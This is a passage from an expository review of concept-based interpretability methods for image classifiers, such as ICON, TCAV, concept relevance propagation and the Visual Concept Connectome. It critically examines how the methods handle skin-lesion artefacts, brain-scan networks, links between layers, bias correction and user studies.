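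The comparison with probes and concept directions is also uneven, because the true values are shares of variance, which ICON estimates and the other methods don't. Rane and colleagues say that part of the other methods' error reflects this difference in scale.

### An artificial artefact in skin photographs

In a more realistic test, Rane and colleagues trained ten melanoma networks, with the microscope lens added to 0% to 90% of the melanoma pictures, and audited them all on the same photographs. At the output, the lens's share of the importance given to the nine artefacts and nine diagnostic classes rose from about 0 to 43%. This share leaves out the unexplained variance.

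The difference in a network's accuracy between test pictures with and without added lenses indicates how much it relied on the lens. This difference grew from 0.2 percentage points in the network trained with 10% to 7.0 points in the one trained with 90%. ICON's share therefore rose with an independent measure of reliance. The sizes of the two measures aren't comparable, because the accuracy is an average over all the classes and the lens appeared only in melanoma pictures.

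The second test used the network trained on images without lenses, and datasets in which the correlation between lenses and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON gave the lens less than 1% on every dataset, while a linear probe gave it up to 12%. The low figure at 0.30 is better evidence than the one at 0.94. At 0.94, melanoma would absorb nearly everything the lens explained, so the strongest-first rule might have hidden a real effect, but the overlap at 0.30 is too small for that.

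A repeat of the test used a timestamp that correlated with the lens but that none of the networks had seen in training. ICON again attributed less than 1% of the total importance to the timestamp. The timestamp's share under the TCAV score, rescaled so that 0.5 counts as no importance, ranged from 0.5% to 11% depending on the dataset. With pattern directions, the share was about 9%.

In both tests, Rane and colleagues assume that an artefact missing from the training data has no true importance. This is probably right, but a network may react to an artefact it was not trained on. Comparing the class scores for the same photographs with and without the artefact would have shown whether the assumption was correct.

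### Brain scans

Rane and colleagues also used 30 concepts, such as sex, income and scanner settings, to audit two networks trained on brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The concepts' true importance was unknown, so they looked for other evidence.

The first network identified binge drinkers with 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed about 40% of the variance in the network's output to sex and almost no additional variance to drinking itself. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it assigned importance to drinking and several health-related concepts too. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, a loss of about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. This supports ICON's result, but the retrained network is a different network, so the drop mainly shows that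 the scans offer little evidence of drinking apart from sex. The remaining 3.3 points may reflect a weak signal of drinking itself.

The second network estimated people's age with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the network's predictions to actual age and 22% to none of the listed concepts. The 77% adds little new information because, for a single output number, it is essentially the squared correlation between predicted and actual age, and the network's R² was already known to be 0.75. It also doesn't rule out shortcuts. If the network partly relied on a concept correlated with age, ICON would attribute the shared variance to age as long as age had the larger weight.

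ICON gave every other concept less than 1%, whereas the linear probe ranked employment status, sex and reaction time highly. Rane and colleagues took the top five concepts from each method, eight in all, and ran two checks:

- They compared the network's error on people among whom a concept no longer correlated with age and on a matched group where it still did. The error should rise if the network uses the concept as a stand-in for age. It changed by at most 0.069 years on average for the six concepts they could test, and no change was significant.
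- They tested whether the predictions still depended on a concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. Three dependencies were significant: the date of the scan, reaction time and frequency of alcohol use. These were ICON's top three after age.

The first check is strong evidence that the network made little use of sex or income as stand-ins for age. It couldn't cover employment status, the probe's top concept, because some age groups had no one in certain categories, such as retired people among the youngest. The second check supports ICON less clearly than the matching top three suggests. Reaction time was also third on the probe's list, and blood pressure, which both methods listed, had a P value of 0.0065, just above the significance threshold of 0.0063. Like ICON, the check also accounts for age and other concepts, so some agreement between them is expected.

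### Variance and influence

A concept can account for much of a layer's variance without affecting the prediction. In the simulation, the 13 concepts that affected only the picture had 72% to 84% of the true importance two layers before the output, but only 1% to 2% at the output. Even a perfect estimate of importance at the earlier layer would have assigned most of it to concepts irrelevant to the prediction. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following each concept through several layers up to the output.

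Conversely, a concept that matters may explain little variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to output two unrelated properties of a list of zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Representation biases* that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output and the hard one only about 5%, although both had the same role in the output. Teaching the network the hard property first narrowed the gap, so the shares depended partly on the order of training.

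At the output, the shares describe the prediction, but only how it varies within the audit dataset. The small network gives the four zebra pictures scores of 6, 6, 6 and 4. The faint stripes in image D account for all of this variation, so stripes get 100%. Grass by itself would explain 11%, but the strongest-first rule correctly gives it nothing. Horse shape adds two points to every score but also gets nothing, because it is the same in all four pictures. It would get a share only if the audit dataset also included pictures of less horse-like things, such as striped shirts.

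## Dependence of one internal concept on another

In a network that recognizes zebras, early layers respond to edges, later layers combine edges into stripes, and the last layer produces a zebra score. Methods that measure how much stripes matter to the zebra score can also measure how much edges matter to stripes, if the target is a concept in a deeper layer instead of a class. FaCT computes the strength of such links exactly, like the 2.9% that curves contributed to wheels in the school-bus picture, but only in a network that its developers modified for the purpose. For ordinary networks, researchers have several ways to weight a link, and the weights mean different things.

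### Reading links from the network's weights

The simplest measure of a link between two units in neighbouring layers is the weight that the upper unit gives to the lower unit's activation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, read the weights of GoogLeNet to find out how one of its units recognises cars. The unit had positive weights from units for windows, wheels and car bodies, at positions that matched a car's layout. Windows raised the car unit's activation at the top of the region it covers and lowered it at the bottom, while wheels did the opposite.

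Concept directions can have weights too. If W is the matrix of weights between two neighbouring layers, a is the direction for wheels in the lower layer and b is the direction for cars in the upper one, then

link = b · (W a)

This is how far a step of length 1 towards wheels moves the upper layer towards cars, before the ReLU.

A weight shows what a feature would do if it were present. If a feature never occurs together with cars, even a large weight from it has no effect when the network processes a picture of a car. Weights are also hard to interpret across several layers, because the ReLUs in between pass some signals and block others, depending on the image. Many units also respond to more than one thing. Olah and colleagues found that, in the layer after its car unit, GoogLeNet spread its representation of cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs. The weights of such a "dog"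 unit therefore include links to cars.

### Passing relevance back through a chosen unit

Achtibat and colleagues measure links for a single image instead. Their method extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a class score and divides it among the units of each layer, working backwards from the output. In its basic form, the rule is

relevance passed from unit j down to unit i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

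where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, zᵢⱼ is what unit i adds to its input and zⱼ is the whole input. Suppose that a wheel unit has a relevance of 3 points and an input of 4, and that curves supply 2 of the 4. Curves then receive half of the wheel unit's relevance, 1.5 points.

The curve unit may also receive relevance from other units, such as one for headlamps. Concept relevance propagation separates these sources by setting the relevance of every unit except the wheel unit to zero at the chosen layer, then continuing backwards as before. All the relevance that reaches the curve unit has now passed through the wheel unit. Summing it over all positions in the image gives one number for the strength of the link between the two units.

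Achtibat and colleagues applied this to a picture of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, in VGG16. They chose a channel (the outputs of one filter at all positions) they had named "animal on branch" from example images. Its relevance came mainly from lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. These contributions are specific to this picture. They note that different routes can activate the channel, so a furry animal on a branch might activate it through other lower channels.

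The condition applies only in the layers where the analyst sets one, and every other layer passes all the relevance through. With a condition on wheels alone, the heatmap merges the curves, the dark rubber and anything else the wheel unit responds to. Adding a second condition on curves isolates their contribution, but if there are layers between the two concepts, the result still sums the relevance from all the routes through those layers. If one route passes down 3 points of relevance and another passes down −2, the total is 1, which looks like a single weak link.

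The link also depends on which class score the analyst starts from. The fraction zᵢⱼ/zⱼ at a given position is the same for every class, but the sum over positions gives more weight to positions that are relevant to the chosen class. In a picture of a car next to a bicycle, the link from curves to wheels can therefore be different for the class "car" than for the class "bicycle".

### The Visual Concept Connectome

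Treating each channel as one concept runs into the problem of the dog units that also represent cars. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, use clusters of activations instead, and find them without any labelled examples. The method takes 50 images of a class, such as tow trucks, and has four steps:

1. Divide each image into segments by clustering its activations in the highest chosen layer. Divide each segment further with the activations of the next layer down, and so on.
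2. Blank out everything around a segment, run it through the network again and average its activations over all positions.
3. Cluster these averages separately for each layer. Each cluster that is large enough counts as a concept, and its centre q is the mean of its segments.
4. Weight the link between every lower concept and every upper one with a test modelled on TCAV.

For the fourth step, they compute a concept activation vector v for the lower concept, using random images as the contrast. They then measure how a small push along v changes the distance between an upper segment's activation and the upper concept's centre:

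S(x) = ∇‖f(a) − q‖ · v

Here a is the activation of segment x in the lower layer, and f is the part of the network between the two layers. The link weight is the fraction of the upper concept's segments for which S(x) is above 0.

#### Sign and threshold

Kowal and colleagues say that S(x) should be positive when the push brings the segment closer to the upper concept, but the printed formula gives the opposite sign. If pushing towards curves shortens the distance to the centre of "wheel" from 5 to 4.9, the gradient of that distance along v is negative. Under the printed formula, a link weight of 0.9 would mean that pushing towards the lower concept moves 90% of the segments away from the upper one.

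The pseudocode in the supplement to *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* doesn't resolve this. It contains the same gradient without a minus sign, and counts segments where S(x) is above 1 instead of 0. A threshold of 1 would exclude every weak effect and make the count depend on the scale of the activations. These may be misprints, but anyone reimplementing the method from the paper has to choose a sign and a threshold.

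#### Why distance to a centre is a poor target

Even with the intended sign, the distance doesn't measure how strongly one concept contributes to another. The centre is the average of the upper concept's segments, so the segments lie on different sides of it. If the layers between the two concepts are linear, a push along v moves the upper activations of all the segments by the same amount in the same direction. This brings segments on one side closer to the centre and moves those on the other side away, so a symmetrical cluster scores 0.5 however strongly the lower concept contributes to the upper one.

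The small zebra network shows the same effect. If its four images formed one cluster, the centre would have an s of 1.625. Adding stripes would move image D (s = 0.5) closer to the centre but A, B and C (s = 2) further away, so stripes would score only 0.25 even though every animal in the cluster is striped. Layers in real networks aren't linear, so scores can move away from 0.5, but the scores depend on the shape of the cluster as well as the strength of the link.

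The averages for ResNet50 fit this concern. The supplement compares the usual version, trained on ImageNet's class labels, with one trained by CLIP's method of matching images to captions:

| Links from | Concepts, ImageNet version | Concepts, CLIP version | Average link weight, ImageNet version | Average link weight, CLIP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Block 2 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
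| Block 3 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Block 4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

The first three averages in each network are near the neutral value of 0.5. They could still come from a mixture of high and low weights, since Kowal and colleagues keep only links that differ significantly from 0.5. The jump to 0.92 coincides with a change of measure. The last set of links, which leads to the class score, uses the ordinary TCAV score instead of the distance.

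#### The validation

Kowal and colleagues tested the concepts and the links between them separately. To test the concepts, they chose one at random in each of four layers and pushed the activations away from it. Accuracy fell faster than when they pushed along random directions. In MobileNetV3, a small image classifier, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.24 for concepts and 0.32 for random directions. The concept directions therefore matter to the network, but this test doesn't involve the links.

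For the links, they computed each concept's average path strength, which is the mean link weight along a path from the concept to the class, averaged over all paths. They report that this strength correlated positively with the sum of the class scores the network gave to the concept's segments in every network they plotted, but they give no coefficient.

The correlation is weak evidence for the links between layers. Every path ends with an ordinary TCAV score, and a concept in the last layer has no other link, so those scores could produce much of the correlation. The class scores are also sums rather than averages, which favours concepts with many segments. Nobody intervened on a lower concept to see whether the upper one changed.

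#### Comparing architectures

Kowal and colleagues used the method to compare three convolutional networks with two vision transformers, analyzing four layers per network and averaging over 50 ImageNet classes. All five networks had many weakly linked concepts in early layers and few strongly linked ones in later layers. In the last layer, about two concepts remained, typically the object and its background. The transformers' final link weights varied more, which Kowal and colleagues interpret as a better ability to tell important concepts from unimportant ones. They suggest this may explain why transformers classify more accurately.

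The architecture may account for some of the difference. In the last block of both ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, any single direction has a TCAV score of 0 or 1. A transformer has at least a non-linear normalisation step at that point, which allows scores in between. The trend towards stronger links also depends on which layers the analyst includes. When the graph included every layer of VGG16, the average link weight fell towards the output instead of rising.

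The convergence on about two concepts is better supported because it doesn't depend on the link weights. However, the clustering affects it, and the rule for discarding small clusters varies with the number of segments in the layer.

### Attributing an upper concept to lower ones

Integrated gradients give a link weight with a size as well as a sign. Kim, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose the Model*, extended the method to pairs of layers in ResNet50. In each layer, they took one activation vector from each of 50,000 images, at a position chosen with probability proportional to its contribution to the output, and clustered these vectors. The cluster centres serve as concept vectors for the whole dataset, so different classes can share them. A sparse regression then approximates the activation at every position p as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors, with a coefficient u for each.

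To find out how much curves contribute to wheels in an image, they rebuild the lower layer from its concepts, scale it up from zero to its full strength, and run each version through the layers in between:

link = Σₚ uₚ · ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂uₚ dt

Here uₚ is the coefficient of curves at position p, t is the scale from 0 to 1, and M measures how well the upper layer matches the wheel vector. In this version, M is the length of the upper activation's projection onto the wheel vector, summed over all positions.

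Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, call the approach interlayer concept attribution and replace the projection with a cosine. They weight each position by how much of the upper concept it contains. A cosine ignores the overall size of the activations, which can differ greatly between images, but the link then measures how large the upper concept is relative to the whole activation, not its absolute amount. Suppose the upper layer has 3 units of wheel and 4 units of road at right angles to each other. The projection onto wheel is 3 and the cosine is 0.6. A lower concept that doubles both leaves the cosine at 0.6, so the score would not reflect the increase in wheel. The cosine would rise to 1 if a lower concept removed the road, even though the amount of wheel stayed the same.

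#### Insertion and deletion tests

Both papers check the links by changing the lower layer. The deletion test sets the coefficients of the lower concepts to zero one after another, starting with the concept that has the largest link to the target. After each step, it runs the altered layer forward and records how strongly the best-matching position in the upper layer still matches the target. The insertion test starts with no concepts and adds them in the same order. If the links are right, the match should fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test.

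*Decompose the Model* reports this for the five most important target concepts in each of 20 images. The links did much better than a random order, which is a weak baseline. Kim, Han and Kwak used 100 images and compared integrated gradients with several other attribution methods between the same pairs of layers. Integrated gradients gave the steepest fall and the fastest rise.

The match sometimes exceeded its original value during insertion. At that point, the layer contained the concepts that support the target but not yet those that suppress it. The match returned to its original value once the suppressing concepts were added back. Negative links therefore have a measurable effect, which a count of positive signs does not show.

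These tests are stronger evidence than the correlation between path strengths and class scores, because they change one layer and observe another. But they test only the order of the links, not their sizes. They also start from the rebuilt activation, which can be far from the real one. In the ResNet50 layers that Kim, Han and Kwak tested, the length of the error was 37% to 69% of that of the activation. A link from something the rebuilt activation misses can't appear in the graph. FaCT avoids this problem by passing only the rebuilt activation to the next layer.

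*Decompose the Model* calls its diagrams causal explanation graphs, but the 2026 paper doesn't claim formal causal identification. One of its examples is a path from "red" in a lower layer through "bird chest" to the class house finch, even though most of the picture is a grey background. This is a plausible account of how the network recognises a bird with red plumage. Recolouring the plumage and measuring both the bird-chest concept and the class score would test it directly.

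### Concepts that share units

Concepts can also form a hierarchy, such as husky, canine, mammal and animal. ImageNet labels huskies but not mammals, so a network trained on it might never need a general concept of a mammal. Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, used WordNet's category tree to test whether networks learn such concepts anyway.

One method first uses gradients to find the positions in a layer that matter most for each concept. It then trains a linear classifier to separate those positions from the ones for other concepts and the background. Finally, it gives each unit (here a whole channel) a Shapley value for each concept, based on how much the classifier's output changes when the unit keeps its real activation instead of a random one, averaged over random sets of other units. Because the method uses the absolute size of the change, a unit that lowers the classifier's output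 for "bird" can score as high as one that raises it.

In a late convolutional layer of VGG19, a deeper relative of VGG16, unit 445 contributed most to animal, vertebrate, mammal and carnivore, and also contributed to canine. Some overlap is unavoidable, because every picture of a carnivore is also a picture of an animal. The category hierarchy can't explain other shared units, such as unit 199, which contributed to both bird and car. The bird classifier responded to the wheels of cars.

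To check the scores, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on only the highest-scoring units and used them to locate objects. For general concepts such as animal, these classifiers did about as well as methods designed for the task, and sometimes better. Twenty units chosen by Shapley value also worked better than 20 chosen by classifier weight or at random. These results show that the units contain information about where the objects are, but not that later layers use it.

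HINT also doesn't measure whether the network uses one concept to compute another. It compares mammal and animal within the same layer, and the overlap between their units is symmetric, like cosine similarity, so it can't show which concept depends on the other. A high overlap between wheels and birds would be a reason to look for an unwanted link, which an intervention could then confirm or rule out.

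### Why the links along a path don't give its total effect

A path from edge to stripe to zebra in a graph of concepts does not establish that edges matter to the zebra score, even if every link on the path is correct.

Suppose that the small network has an earlier layer with a number e for edges, and that s = max(e, 0.5). Images A, B and C have an e of 2, and D has an e of 0.2. This gives the same amounts of stripes as before, so the zebra scores don't change. The slopes are:

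| Image | Edges to stripes | Stripes to zebra score | Edges to zebra score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Average of the four images** | **0.75** | **1** | **0** |

A small increase in edges doesn't change the zebra score of any of the four images, although multiplying the two links' positive averages suggests a rise of 0.75 per unit of edges. Edges affect stripes only in images where the score is already saturated and no longer responds to stripes. Counting positive signs gives 0.75 for the link from edges to stripes and 0.25 for the link from stripes to the score, so the path would have an average strength of 0.5 even though it has no effect.

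Multiplying the slopes within each image before averaging gives the correct answer, 0, but the same approach doesn't work for contributions. In image A, edges account for 1.5 of the 2 units of stripes, or 75%, and stripes contribute 4 points to the score. Multiplying these gives edges a contribution of 3 points. But removing the edges reduces s from 2 to 0.5 and the score from 6 to 4, a loss of only 2 points. The product is wrong because the first unit of stripes supplies all 4 points, and half of that unit is present without any edges.

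Real networks also have many paths between two concepts. If edges raised the score through stripes and lowered it equally through foliage, the path through stripes would look important even though the total effect was zero. When effects are measured as slopes, the total effect is the sum over all paths, including those through parts of the activation that nobody has named. The graphs in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* show only a few concepts per layer for readability, so the sum of the visible paths may be far from the total.

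The total effect is easier to measure directly, by changing the lower concept and running the rest of the network to the output. Kowal and colleagues did something similar when they suppressed concepts and recorded accuracy, but they didn't compare the drop in accuracy with the path strengths. The insertion and deletion tests compare links with effects, but only between one chosen layer and the next.

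Attribution graphs show links of the same kind. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace parts of a language model with a learned dictionary of features and hold its attention patterns fixed for one prompt, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. Because the links describe the replacement model, the researchers test selected paths by changing features in the original model and observing the output.

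## What concept measurements have shown practitioners about trained models

Practitioners have mostly used the TCAV score, because it works on an already trained network and needs only example pictures. It has revealed associations, some undesirable, that nobody deliberately taught a network. Few of these findings came with an independent check, such as editing the concept out of the pictures and seeing whether the prediction changed.

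### Associations in image classifiers

Kim and colleagues tested GoogLeNet and Inception V3 for colours, objects, gender and race, none of which were classes in either network. Many of the scores were relative, so each concept competed with related ones. Some results were unsurprising, such as red for fire engines and huskies for dogsleds. Three others were less expected:

| Class | Concept with a high score | Earlier evidence |
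|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell | Arms | A generated picture of a dumbbell included an arm |
| Ping-pong ball | A particular race | Stock and Cisse had described the association |
| Apron | "Female" | None cited |

The dumbbell result has the best support. The arms direction came from only 30 pictures, but Mordvintsev and colleagues had earlier generated a picture that strongly activated a network's dumbbell unit, and it showed an arm holding the dumbbell even though they had supplied no examples of arms. However, both methods identify what would raise the network's response to dumbbells, so neither shows whether the network can recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor. Testing the network on photographs of dumbbells with and without arms would show that.

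For ping-pong balls, the TCAV score quantified a known association, which was stronger in layers closer to the output. The apron result is the weakest. Pfau and colleagues later found that seemingly unrelated colours also passed TCAV's significance test for the apron class, so passing it is little evidence that "female" matters to that class.

Even a correct score for race wouldn't show that a network makes more mistakes for some people than for others. For the class basketball, perceived race and gender had high TCAV scores but no clear contribution. Schrouff and colleagues also tried a few hand-picked pictures with strong minority attributes, and the network still recognised basketball. Comparing its accuracy across groups of players would test for this difference in mistakes more directly than either score.

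### Medical models

Kim and colleagues computed TCAV scores for a model that grades diabetic retinopathy. For grade 4, the most severe, the signs that doctors look for scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. For grade 1, microaneurysms, which are typical of that grade, scored high, but so did aneurysms typical of a higher grade. They link this last result to the fact that the model often graded mild cases as moderate.

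The TCAV score doesn't explain the over-grading, though. Suppose the model chooses the grade with the highest class score. If more aneurysms raise the grade 1 score by 1 point and the grade 2 score by 3, they push the model towards grade 2. If the figures are swapped, they push it towards grade 1, but the TCAV score for grade 1 is 1.0 in both cases. Explaining the over-grading would require measuring how sensitive the difference between the two class scores is to aneurysms, or testing the model on pictures with the aneurysms edited out. One way to follow the doctor's advice, reducing only the aneurysms' effect on the grade 1 score, could make over-grading worse. Kim and colleagues don't report changing the model.

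#### Regression concept vectors

Doctors often work with measurements, such as the size of a cell nucleus, rather than with signs that are either present or absent. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, therefore replace the linear classifier with a regression:

1. Measure the concept in each of a set of images. About 30 may be enough.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the measurement from a layer's activations.
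3. Scale the regression's weights to length 1. The result is a regression concept vector, which points towards larger values of the measurement.
4. Take its dot product with the gradient of the output to get a sensitivity for each image.

To summarise the sensitivities for a class, they use a bidirectional relevance score:

Br = R² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

R² measures how well the regression predicts the concept in new images, so a poorly estimated direction lowers the score. Dividing each score by the largest absolute score among the tested concepts then puts every score between −1 and 1.

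They applied this to a network that detects breast tumours in tissue images with 92% accuracy. The concepts were the area of the nuclei and three measures of their texture, taken from 300 image patches in which people had outlined the nuclei:

| Concept | TCAV score | Br |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Contrast | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Uniformity (angular second moment) | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Correlation between neighbouring pixels | 0.01 | −1.00 |

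Both scores suggest that uneven texture raises the tumour output, which Graziani and colleagues consider in line with clinical guidelines. The result for area is less clear, because a TCAV score of 0.34 means that larger nuclei raise the output in only about a third of the images, while the positive Br means that they raise it on average. If both scores come from the same images, the increases in that third must be large enough to outweigh the decreases in the rest.

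Br doesn't measure the size of an effect either. In the small zebra network, the sensitivities to stripes are 0, 0, 0 and 4, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation is 0.5. The sensitivity to horse shape is 2 for every image, so the standard deviation is zero and the ratio is infinite. It would still be infinite if every sensitivity were 0.002.

In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the directions for elongation and perimeter were 174 degrees apart, almost exactly opposite. Elongation scored 0.92 and perimeter −0.92, but a step towards "more elongated" is nearly the same as a step towards "shorter perimeter", so the scores can't show which property the network uses.

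For retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of babies born early, Graziani and colleagues report that the regression predicted the curvature, twisting and width of blood vessels with an R² of about 0.8 at best. This shows that the measurements can be decoded from the network, but not that the network uses them. Being able to decode them is hardly surprising, because the network's input was a map of the vessels.

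### Debugging with ConceptExplainer

*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive tool for people without expertise in deep learning. It uses ACE to find and rank the concepts for each class. ACE found 1,211 concepts for 143 ImageNet classes in GoogLeNet, and the tool groups these further so that users can see which ones several classes share.

Zebras and lionfish shared stripe concepts, and the three highest-scoring concepts for zebra were all stripe patterns. Huang and colleagues report that GoogLeNet regularly misclassified pictures of zebras and lionfish when it detected no stripes. In one zebra picture that it labelled as a llama, the zebras were very small and the main concepts were grass and sky. The missing stripes are a plausible cause, but the zebras' other features were also small and the network may have missed those too. Enlarging the zebras, with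 and without their stripes, would distinguish between the two explanations.

The tool also exposed errors in the data. GoogLeNet classified 11 pictures labelled "tiger cat" as tigers, and they did appear to show tigers. This is the most secure of the tool's findings, because anyone can check it by looking at the pictures. But the concept scores weren't needed to find these errors, because the tool also lists which classes the network confuses. The scores did show that tiger stripes counted strongly against the class "tiger cat".

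### Findings that led to a changed model

More recent work has used concept directions to correct networks. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) start from a few images with a suspected artefact, such as a plaster next to a mole, and compute its concept direction. They rank all the other images by how far their activations lie along this direction, have a person check the highest-ranked ones, and recompute the direction with the corrected labels. They then use the final labels to retrain or adjust the network so that it stops relying on the artefact. They report success on four medical datasets, covering skin, the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. The ranking shows only where the artefact is present, so tests before and after the correction are needed to show whether the network relied on it.

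In one collection of skin photographs, coloured patches appear beside benign lesions, so a classifier may treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. *S²COPE* (2026) trains a generator that describes concepts in words, and it produced "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" without anyone naming the artefact. The researchers then removed pictures with these concepts from the training data and retrained the last part of the classifier. Before retraining, inserting a patch made the classifier miss 74.9% of the malignant lesions it had previously recognised. Afterwards, inserting a patch still made it miss 59.9%. Finding the concepts required no labels for the patches, but choosing which concepts to filter out did.

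*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for a harmful direction without such labels. It splits a layer's activations into concept vectors and examines the network's gradients along them. Suppressing the suspicious vectors substantially improved accuracy for the worst-served group on two standard tests, one with birds on misleading backgrounds and one with celebrity portraits. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses links between concepts inside vision transformers, and flags any concept that is strongly linked to the target but rarely occurs with it in ordinary pictures. The choice of pictures is therefore important, because the method will miss any concept that accompanies the target in all of them, however irrelevant it is.

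*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five correction methods under harder conditions, with little data and an artefact that accompanied the class almost everywhere, including in the tuning data. Two of the methods used concept directions. One removes the artefact's direction from the activations, and the other retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity along that direction. The three methods based on explanations generally did better than the two that weren't. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds edited images to the training data instead of using a concept direction. Bender helped develop that method, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

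Delzer and Bender also report that all the methods except Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation need labels showing which images contain the artefact, and that one automatic labelling method worked poorly for complex features. The tuning data also contained too few unusual cases, such as a malignant lesion with a patch, to choose reliable settings. A concept measurement can identify a plausible artefact, but practitioners still have to collect enough images that break its correlation with the class.

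### Whether the explanations help people

Schrouff and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict what a network will do. They showed 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners 40 pictures each and asked them to guess whether an Inception network would label each picture "zebra". Everyone received basic information about the network, including its accuracy and some training pictures. One group also saw how much concepts such as stripes and horse shape usually contribute to the zebra class as a whole, and another saw this along with the concepts' contributions for each picture.

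| Explanation | Participants | Correct guesses | Agreement between participants (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% | 0.35 |
| Whole class | 28 | 65% | 0.28 |
| Whole class and each picture | 23 | 82% | 0.60 |

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The class-wide explanation didn't help and may have hurt slightly. Schrouff and colleagues point out that the task was about single pictures, many of them deliberately difficult, so it may have been a poor test of class-wide explanations. But a TCAV score is also class-wide, so the result is a reason not to assume that the score lets people predict individual cases.

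In the third group, accuracy rose most for pictures that the network classified correctly, from 66% to 84%. For the 11 pictures that the network misclassified, accuracy rose only from 68% to 74%, which was not significant. People who want to find a network's errors would benefit most from help with the misclassified ones.

The improvement may also overstate how much participants understood. The contributions measure how concepts changed the network's zebra probability, so they tend to be near zero when that probability is very low. In one example, a cross between a donkey and a zebra, all the contributions were zero and the network classified the animal as "not zebra". Participants could have guessed this answer from the height of the bars without considering stripes. Some asked whether zero scores meant a negative prediction. Comparing participants with a group that saw the same bars without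 the concept names would show how much the concepts themselves helped.

Huang and colleagues evaluated ConceptExplainer with ten people, nine of them computer science graduate students, in sessions that averaged 86 minutes. Participants examined the concepts for single classes, compared similar classes and then explored freely. Most rated the tool easy to understand, use and learn, and a couple noticed the mislabelled tigers without prompting. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether participants' conclusions about the network were correct. Some of their questions also remained unanswered, such as why the network misclassified pictures with strongly positive concepts and why the lettering on a police van had a negative score.

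Neither study involved people making decisions in their own work. Graziani and colleagues designed their method for physicians but left tests with physicians to future work.

### Räz's argument about concepts

Both the bias findings and the user studies assume that the name on a concept direction is right. Tim Räz, a philosopher of science, questions this assumption. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues as follows:

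1. A concept has an extension, which is the set of things it applies to, and a meaning. Part of the meaning of "cat" is that cats are animals and usually have fur. A network possesses some of this meaning if it represents such relations.
2. Networks seem to learn relations between concepts that nobody labelled. Bau and colleagues, for example, found that a network trained to name scenes had learned to detect aeroplanes, which helped it to recognise airfields and hangars.
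3. To detect such a concept, people have to supply examples of it or recognise it in pictures that the method selects or generates.
4. A limited set of examples is compatible with many meanings.
5. The methods are therefore unreliable at identifying which concept a network has learned.

The fourth premise draws on two older arguments. Quine argued that pointing at something doesn't settle what one is referring to. Where people see an aeroplane, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Van Fraassen argued that the best explanation on a list may still be false, because the list may omit the true one. A method that matches units to a fixed list of labels has this problem. TCAV partly avoids it because users can add any concept they can illustrate with examples, but the examples still don't settle what the concept means.

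The second and fifth premises seem to conflict. If nobody can tell whether a unit detects aeroplanes, it is hard to claim that the network has learned how aeroplanes relate to hangars. Räz says only that these relations would count as knowledge of meaning if researchers could confirm them. Some of the evidence also doesn't depend on knowing what a unit detects. If switching off one unit makes a network worse at recognising both hangars and airfields, the two classes share something.

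Räz proposes combining methods that can fail in different ways. For example, the TCAV score for arms agrees with the generated picture of a dumbbell. But these two methods aren't fully independent, because both test networks trained on photographs and identify what raises a response. Räz also proposes using artificial data with labels for the parts as well as the classes. Elements, the collection of coloured shapes, has such labels, and experiments with it showed that a direction for "red" can also represent triangles.

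### What a high stripe score shows about zebras

A high TCAV score for stripes could reflect knowledge about zebras, a regularity in the photographs or the analyst's choice of examples.

The choice of examples is the easiest explanation to test. In the small network, a single horse among the striped pictures distorted the score. A classifier can separate striped pictures from others accurately and still have this problem. *Probing the Probes* compared ordinary concept directions with deliberately wrong ones, trained to detect features that merely accompany the concept. It found that linear classifiers often achieve high accuracy while relying heavily on such features. An analyst can repeat the test with striped shirts, striped wallpaper and pairs of pictures that differ only in their stripes. If the score stays high, the choice of examples is an unlikely explanation, though the concept labelled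 "stripes" might still include any high-contrast parallel edges.

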